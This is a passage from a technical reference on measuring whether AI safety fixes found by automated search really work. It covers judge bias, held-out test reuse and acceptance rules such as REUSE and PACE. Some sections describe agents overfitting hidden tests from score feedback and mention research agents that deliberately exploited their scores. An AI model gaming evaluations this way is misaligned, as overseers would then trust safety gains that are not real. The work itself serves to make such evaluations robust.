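Here nᵢ is the number of items, nⱼ the number of judges and nᵣ the number of repeated gradings. The first term comes from models doing better on some items than others. The second comes from judges favouring particular models, the third from judges favouring particular models on particular items, and the last from random variation. Every term except the second gets smaller as the number of items grows. With one judge scoring answers from 0 to 5, even unlimited items would leave the smallest reliably detectable difference at 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in the published papers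 that Anand examined was 0.28 points.

Those limits come from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and current judges agree more. Even so, on one benchmark scored by its own protocol, two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77. A search makes the problem worse because it favours candidates that its judge happens to score highly. The developer should therefore confirm the winner with a judge that the search did not use.

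Asking a judge which of two answers is better, instead of having it score each one, removed nearly all of the second term. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the developer has to test both orders. Preferences also don't measure the failure rate that a safety case may need.

When the evaluation measures a failure rate, the number of items needed depends on the judge's accuracy. If a judge correctly labels a share q₁ of good answers and a share q₀ of bad ones, a model with true pass rate θ gets an expected score of (1 − q₀) + θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1). This follows from the bias formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer turns a true 10-point gain into 8 points, so confirming it takes about 1.6 times as many items. A larger test can make up for that. The problem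 is worse if the judge passes more of the candidate's bad answers than the incumbent's. If it correctly labels 90% of the incumbent's bad answers but only 85% of the candidate's, and both models fail 40% of the time, the candidate appears two points better.

Human labels can correct this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set of human-labelled answers to estimate the judge's error rates and remove the bias. In the example above, the calibration set would need answers from both the candidate and the incumbent, because the judge makes different mistakes on each. The corrected estimate can be imprecise when the judge is weak. In simulations in *Efficient Inference* where the judge was right only 60% of the time, a classical correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from newer methods.

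When a judge or model is rerun, the software may return a stored response instead of generating a new one. This happened 99.8% of the time when Anand first asked judges to grade answers again, and it would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

### Spending part of the budget on different tests

Evaluating a winner with new items, seeds or judges, however many, cannot show whether its gain carries over to another test of the same failure. The drop in the gain on another test can be larger than luck would produce, as the single-benchmark prompt injection search showed.

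The number of different tests then matters more than the number of items in each. Suppose a fix's true gain varies between tests of the same failure with a standard deviation of 5 points, and v is 0.1. If the developer spends 800 items on one new benchmark, the estimate of the average gain across such tests has a standard error of 5.1 points. Splitting the same 800 items evenly across four benchmarks reduces the standard error to 2.7 points.

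If the fix does well on several other benchmarks, a developer who only has to decide whether to adopt it could skip testing it on new items from the original benchmark, since luck in the search doesn't help it on benchmarks the search didn't use. But if it does badly on them, the developer won't know why. Testing on new items from the original benchmark would show whether the gain was luck, in which case the next candidate may be worth trying, or real but narrow, in which case the search needs different benchmarks.

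### What a 64-item audit achieved

Hu and Tang tested a small check of this kind on their loops. They scored the starting and current instructions on items the loop had never used for selection, and compared the difference (the estimated gain) with the gain on 300 further held-out items. The table gives the average bias and the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated gain, in percentage points, for loops that selected on 16 or 256 items.

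| How the gain was estimated | Extra evaluations | Bias, 16 items | Error, 16 items | Bias, 256 items | Error, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Loop's own score, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

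For the loops with 16 selection items, auditing the winner on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit used the equivalent of about a tenth of the loop's own budget. But the average true gain was 6.2 points, so the remaining error was nearly as large as the gain. The audit would give an unbiased average over many loops, but a developer with one loop could easily see no gain where there was one.

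The errors are consistent with a per-item variance of about 0.17, after allowing for noise in the 300 items used as ground truth. With that variance, the sample-size formula gives about 350 items to confirm a 6.2-point gain. Hu and Tang also conclude that confirming gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

With 256 selection items, the loop's own score had a smaller typical error than either audit, despite its bias. Replacing that score with one from a fresh test much smaller than the selection set can therefore make the estimate worse. The fresh test is still useful as a check for bias, so the developer should keep both scores.

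### Shrinking the score instead

A developer can also correct the winning score without running new tests, by replacing it with the expected true gain, using the formula given earlier, μ + h²(m − μ). In the running example, this lowers a winner's measured gain from 13.2 points to 8.5.

This needs a prior for how good the average candidate is (μ) and how much the candidates differ (which sets h²). Berman and colleagues estimate both from the experiment itself, using the average result and the spread that remains after subtracting the noise. With 150 normally distributed gains, the estimate of h² would typically be within about 0.05 of the true value. With ten candidates, the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 0.75.

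When the prior is right, shrinkage in the example leaves an uncertainty of 2.4 points, about the same as a fresh test on 170 items with no seed noise. The developer can also combine the shrunk estimate with a fresh test result, weighting each by its precision. If the shrunk estimate is 8.5 points and a fresh 200-item test of a prompt-based fix gives 6 points, the combined estimate is 7.2 points, with an uncertainty of 1.6 points.

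Berman and colleagues compared corrections and recommend different methods for different situations. Uncorrected scores work well for choosing a winner, and give the best estimate of its gain when one option is far ahead. When the options are close, Berman and colleagues prefer cross-fitting to remove bias. Cross-fitting chooses a winner on half of the data, estimates its gain on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In simulations based on a commercial testing platform where 82% of the options had no effect, shrinkage had the smallest squared error with few options, but resampling methods overtook it as the number grew. The simulations stopped at ten options, so they offer limited guidance for a search over 150.

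Shrinkage can correct too much or too little. It shrinks a real breakthrough too much because it treats the winner as one more draw from the same distribution as the other fixes. Suppose 149 fixes have true gains with a standard deviation of 2 points and one truly gains 15. With errors of 3 points, a measured gain of 15 would shrink to less than 6. Shrinkage corrects too little if the incumbent was unlucky on these items, because that inflates the average measured gain along with the winner's. This is why, in Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, the bias of the shrunk estimate was close to zero overall but ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings.

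Taking the prior from an earlier search would avoid the second problem if the two searches are similar. In an exploratory analysis, Hu and Tang took priors for their acceptance rule from a different model on the same task, and the rule kept much of its value. When the priors came from a different task, the rule did no better than an ordinary significance test. So results from past sycophancy fixes might be a poor guide to deception fixes. A prior about chance error also won't correct for a transfer gap.

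### A budget for 150 candidates

The budget below uses the running example, with v = 0.1, a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 2 points and true gains with a standard deviation of 4 points. It assumes that the developer already knows the seed noise from earlier searches and wants to confirm a gain of about 5 points. Every stage uses new items, and the evaluations include the incumbent's answers.

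| Stage | With 150 candidates | Evaluations | With 1,500 candidates | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | All candidates on 200 items | 30,200 | All candidates on 200 items | 300,200 |
| Shortlist | Top 5 methods, one new training run each, 400 items | 2,400 | Top 10 methods, otherwise the same | 4,400 |
| Retraining | Best method, three new runs, 800 items | 3,200 | The same | 3,200 |
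| Different tests | Those three models on four other benchmarks of 200 items | 3,200 | Eight other benchmarks | 6,400 |
| **Total** | | **39,000** | | **314,200** |

With 150 candidates, the steps after the search use 23% of the evaluations. They use a much smaller share of the training compute, because the eight extra runs take half a GPU-hour each, or four GPU-hours in total, compared with 75 for the search.

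The shortlist stage raises the average true gain of the chosen method from 8.5 to about 9.3 points, provided the developer combines the new results with the shrunk search scores. The retraining stage has a standard error of 1.6 points, so results for a method that truly gains 9.3 points would support a claim of at least five points about three times in four. The four other benchmarks estimate the average gain across different tests with a standard error of about 3 points, if the gain varies between them as much as assumed above. They are the least certain part of the plan because suitable benchmarks may not exist.

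If the developer expects only one or two of the 150 candidates to work, the shortlist should be closer to 20. Testing 20 methods the same way would take 8,400 evaluations and ten GPU-hours. If the fixes are prompts, the developer can use the chosen prompt once on 800 items in the retraining stage, which takes 1,600 evaluations.

With 1,500 candidates, the search costs ten times as much, but checking the winner costs only about 60% more and makes up 4.5% of the total. Most of that 60% goes to more kinds of test, because a longer search is more likely to find a fix that works on the original benchmarks and little else. The number of items needed to confirm one method doesn't depend on how many others the developer tried, as long as the items are new.

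The longer search raises the winner's average true gain from 8.5 to 10.7 points before any shortlist. That 2.2-point increase takes 270,000 evaluations and 675 GPU-hours, while the five-method shortlist added 0.8 points with 2,400 evaluations and 2.5 GPU-hours. A developer who can't run the larger search would do better to test 150 candidates on 200 items each than to spread the original 30,000 evaluations over 1,500 candidates. With 20 items per candidate, the winner's measured gain would be about 28 points, but its true gain would average only 6.4, compared with 8.5 for the best of 150.

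## What happens when the same held-out test is used again and again

The budget for 150 candidates assumed new items at every stage, but a developer may have only one protected set of safety items and many fixes to test on it. Suppose the winner of a search fails its fresh evaluation. The developer goes back, tries a different kind of fix and tests the next winner on the same items. The first result has now helped to shape the second candidate, so the items are no longer fresh. (Worked figures in this section are calculations made for this reference unless the text names a study.)

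*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates reusing a held-out test from two other problems, choosing the best of several candidates and running many tests. Those two cause errors even when every round uses new items, and correcting for the number of tests deals with them. But standard corrections also assume that nobody used the test items to come up with the candidates, which stops being true once the first result can influence the search.

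### How little feedback is enough

Suppose an agent submits 150 sets of random answers to a hidden test of 200 yes-or-no questions and learns only whether each set scored above or below half. It reverses every set that scored below half, then takes the most common answer to each question across all 150 sets. Each set is right only about 3 points more often than chance, but combining them adds up these small advantages, and the final answers score about 75%. The agent would still score 50% on new questions. Keeping the best of the 150 sets would have given about 59% on the hidden test.

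The AARs in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study submitted predictions for the test data and got a score each time, so in principle they could have done this. It is harder with a safety fix, because an agent that changes a model's training can't choose the model's answer to each hidden test item. But the agent can still combine several small changes that each happened to raise the score, and some of those chance gains will add up.

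The number of possible result sequences limits the damage from reusing a test. After k yes-or-no results there are 2ᵏ possible sequences, and each could lead the agent to a different final candidate. In the worst case, luck can inflate the final candidate's score as much as in a search that scored 2ᵏ candidates side by side. Ten results allow for 1,024 candidates, and 150 results allow for about 10⁴⁵. A numerical score can carry more information than a yes-or-no result. On a 200-item test, it has 201 possible values and carries up to 7.7 bits.

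### Telling the search less

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. The developer keeps a development set, which the search may use freely, and a protected set, which the search can query only through a program. For each candidate the search submits, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the program returns the development score, which reveals only that the sets agree. If they differ by more, the program returns the protected score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

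The answers stay close to the true values for a very large number of questions, as long as few of them use any of the budget. But the method needs a large protected set. With 200 items in each set and a pass rate of 60%, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 4.9 points from chance alone. To keep chance differences from using the budget more than one time in twenty, the threshold would have to be about ten points, and the program would then miss most overfitting smaller than ten points.

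In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It reports a submission's score only if that score beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a step of five points, the reported score can rise at most 20 times, which limits what competitors can learn from it. Their bound on the error of the best reported score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test items, so halving it takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for ordinary chance error. The Ladder also hides any improvement smaller than its step, which would include many late refinements.

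#### REUSE

Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, tells the search only which candidate it adopted, if any. The test items can then influence later proposals only through the record of earlier decisions. For any record that someone could write down in advance, the next candidates don't depend on the items, so an ordinary test of them is valid. Nobody knows beforehand which record will occur, so REUSE divides its permitted error, α, among all of them. In round t, after p adoptions and with m candidates per round, each candidate gets this share:

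**δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · mᵖ⁺¹]**

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to spread p adoptions over the earlier rounds, and the power of m counts the possibilities for which candidate was adopted each time and which one is now being tested. The other factors keep the total at or below α.

REUSE then uses only the items on which a candidate and the incumbent get different results. It calculates the probability that the candidate would win at least as many of these items as it did if each were decided by a fair coin toss. A candidate passes if this probability is below a preset share of δ, and REUSE adopts the passing candidate with the highest score. It uses the rest of δ to calculate a lower limit on the gain.

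With probability at least 1 − α, every change that REUSE adopts during the run is a true improvement, and the total gain is at least the sum of the lower limits. A developer could cite that minimum in a safety case, although it covers only new items of the same kind and not the transfer gap.

The drawback is that later candidates need much stronger evidence. The table uses Sun and colleagues' formula to estimate how large a candidate's true gain must be before REUSE is likely to adopt the candidate. It assumes one candidate per round, α = 5%, an even split of δ between the test and the lower limit, and results that differ on 20% of the items.

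| Test items | First round | Round 150, after five adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 points | Not possible |
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 8.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3.9 points |

On the 200-item test, a candidate in round 150 would fail even if it won all 40 items where results differed. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of threshold rules, the threshold has to rise at a comparable rate, or an adaptive search can eventually get a false improvement accepted.

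The test of REUSE used a program that predicts forest type from tabular data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every rule used the same test items throughout a run. The table gives results over 30 runs. An adoption counts as false if the change brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule for adopting a change | True gain, 2,000 items | Adoptions per run | False adoptions in 30 runs | True gain, 10,000 items | False adoptions in 30 runs |
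|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it scores higher | 7.0 points | 13.0 | 75 | 7.2 points | 71 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.5 points | 6.4 | 4 | 7.2 points | 3 |
| 5% error split evenly over all tests | 2.4 points | 1.3 | 0 | 6.9 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.0 points | 3.2 | 0 | 7.2 points | 0 |

REUSE avoided false adoptions without losing any of the final gain. Its lead over the evenly split test on 2,000 items is harder to explain. If both methods allowed 5% error and tested eight candidates per round, REUSE's bar was lower only in the first six rounds and before its first adoption. Something else must have contributed, such as how each run's proposals developed. Thirty runs without a false adoption are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10% per run, so confidence in the guarantee rests mainly on the proof.

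The proof doesn't cover searches like those of Chen, Wen and Kirchner, whose AARs read numerical scores. A developer could let AARs see scores on the search benchmarks and use REUSE on a separate protected set, which would probably need thousands of items.

### Betting on one candidate at a time

PACE, a test by ZayxShawn, lets a developer check the evidence after every item. It keeps a stake that grows or shrinks by half each time the candidate and the incumbent disagree. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each disagreement is at best a fair bet, so the stake can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, no matter when the developer stops.

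A candidate needs eight straight wins for its stake to reach 20, and each loss adds about 1.7 to the number of wins needed. The fixed bet also makes small improvements hard to confirm. If the candidate wins less than 63% of the disagreements, its stake tends to shrink over time, however many items the developer has. When results differ on 20% of items, a 63% win rate corresponds to a true gain of about five points. Betting a tenth of the stake instead of half would lower this limit to about one point, but the candidate would then need 32 straight wins.

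In ZayxShawn's runs with one large improvement available, PACE adopted that improvement and nothing else. With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 74 points on average, compared with 54 for greedy acceptance, which adopts any change that scores higher. The greedy result varied widely between runs, so the difference in averages may be due to chance. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE here. When the available improvement was only about 18 points, PACE gained 14 and greedy acceptance gained 18, but 17% of the changes that greedy acceptance adopted were harmful.

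On a second arithmetic test and a science test, where no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance adopted 12 to 16 changes per run. Between 67% and 93% of these changes did not improve performance on separate items. PACE adopted no changes on either test.

PACE's 5% limit applies to each decision, not to a whole run, and reusing the test items weakens even the per-decision limit. If an agent designed a candidate after seeing results on these items, the bets may no longer be fair. ZayxShawn treats whether PACE is safe under reuse as a question for experiments and doesn't claim to have proved it.

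### Reporting a result after the search

A developer who has finished searching may only want a reliable estimate of how well the result will perform. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called SIREN, which freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores them on items that the search did not use. It then splits these items into two parts many times. In each split, it uses one part to weight the candidates, giving more weight to higher scores, and the other to measure their weighted average performance. SIREN averages these results over all splits. To get a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the items, which takes much less computation than repeating the search.

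The interval is accurate for large pools, but only for the finished search and its fixed shortlist. It also requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, which rules out giving all the weight to the top candidate unless its lead is clear enough. In their main experiments, Yang Xu and colleagues use a setting that gives similar weights to candidates with similar scores. If one candidate passes 70% of items and four others pass 60%, the best candidate gets a weight of only 22% under that setting, and SIREN would report about 62%. A developer who plans to deploy the best candidate should use a setting that puts nearly all the weight on it.

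SIREN can't make used test items fresh again. If the developer reads its report and then resumes searching, the next report on the same pool of items has the same problem as any other reused test.

### Better decisions without a better final result

Rules that make better individual decisions may not lead to a better final model. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. Select-then-confirm chooses a candidate on half of the items and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The paired test requires significance at the 5% level, and the calibrated threshold uses results from an earlier pilot. The table shows their results with 16 selection items. The column for the value of one decision comes from a separate exploratory analysis that used fresh items for each decision. The other columns combine the 32 complete runs for each rule, with averages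 and totals calculated for this reference.

| Rule | Value of one decision | Average gain of a whole run | Changes adopted | Harmful changes adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.5 points | 7.2 points | 69 | 19 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.1 points | 5.6 points | 31 | 5 |
| Paired test at 5% | +0.1 points | 2.0 points | 3 | 0 |
| Calibrated threshold | +0.3 points | 5.0 points | 50 | 15 |

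Greedy acceptance made the worst individual decisions but had the highest average gain. Its leads over select-then-confirm and the calibrated threshold could be due to chance. PACE isn't in the table because Hu and Tang tested it only on individual decisions. Its average value in those tests was close to zero with 16 items.

This is partly because the best opportunities tend to come early, since most rewrites after the first did harm. Suppose an early candidate has a true gain of eight points. On 16 items with a per-item variance of 0.2, greedy acceptance adopts it about 76% of the time, and a test at the 5% significance level only about 18%. In the analysis of individual decisions, most candidates came from later rounds, when rejecting every candidate is usually a good policy.

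Greedy acceptance may also become stricter as a run goes on, because an incumbent with a lucky score is harder to beat (Hu and Tang call this "lock-in"). On fresh items, a candidate that lowers accuracy by nine points would still score higher than the incumbent about 21% of the time. If luck has inflated the incumbent's score by 13.6 points, the average in Hu and Tang's later rounds, the candidate's chance of adoption falls to 2% or less, provided it does not benefit from the same luck. Greedy acceptance would then offer much of the protection of a stricter rule. Drawing new selection items in every round removes that protection. When Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with three runs, the final gain was no higher.

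#### When a harmful change costs more than a missed gain

Average accuracy gives a lost point and a missed point the same weight, but a safety team may not. In the 32 runs, greedy acceptance adopted 14 more harmful changes than select-then-confirm and gained 1.6 points more per run, or about 51 points in total. Select-then-confirm would be the better rule if each harmful adoption did additional harm equivalent to more than about 3.7 points of accuracy. For the 5% test, the threshold is about 8.6 points. These are rough estimates, because Hu and Tang's measurements of individual changes have an error of 1.5 to 2 points.

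The additional harm depends on how the developer uses the loop. A harmful change that a later one corrects may waste only computing time if just the final model is deployed, but if every adopted change goes straight to users, each one can do damage before anyone notices. A change that improves the test score might also weaken a safeguard that the test doesn't cover. Hu and Tang's tasks have no such side effects, so their results don't establish which rule is best for alignment fixes. They show that a strict rule on a very small test can prevent most progress. The calibrated threshold also didn't prevent much harm, since 15 of its 50 adoptions lowered accuracy.

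### Does reuse do as much harm as theory allows?

Machine learning researchers have reused popular benchmarks for years with less damage than the worst case would suggest. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a widely used image recognition benchmark, by closely following the original procedure. Models scored lower on the new images but kept nearly the same order, and improvements on the old test carried over to the new one. This suggests that scores fell because the new images were somewhat harder, not because years of reuse had produced false progress. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little serious overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and the final ranking is based on another.

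These results may not carry over to small safety tests. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 images, so chance error is about 16 times smaller than on a 200-item test. The people who reused it were also mostly trying to build better image models, while some AARs deliberately exploited their scores. Speed matters mainly because an agent can go through many rounds of feedback before anyone replaces the test.

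Automated searches also provide some reassuring evidence. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, greedy acceptance tested up to 1,600 candidates per run on the same items, yet it overstated the final gain by only 0.4 points with 2,000 items and 0.15 points with 10,000. They also cite a 2026 study of machine learning research agents by Bertran, Roth and Wu as one of the studies that found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

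Although those runs with 2,000 items overstated the total gain only slightly, 19% of their greedy adoptions brought no improvement. Smaller tests leave more room for overstatement. Hu and Tang's loops tried at most 80 candidates, but even with 256 items, slightly more than a typical benchmark in the AAR searches, they overstated final scores by 1 to 5 points. That could account for all of a three-point refinement.

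### How often studies keep their test separate

In a census with an October 2026 cut-off, Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Under a broad definition, 90% evaluated the final system on something beyond the development tasks. Only 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in selection. That share was 45% in a random sample that a person coded independently, so the true figure may be lower than 60%.

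Even fewer studies repeated the search. Of the 90 studies, 22% ran the full loop at least twice more and evaluated the results outside the search, compared with 14% in the human-coded sample. One clean test can establish that a particular model improved, which may be all a developer needs to deploy it, but not that the same search would work again on the next model.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also want the final test to have an independent grader, since new items don't help much if the AI judge that guided the search grades them too.
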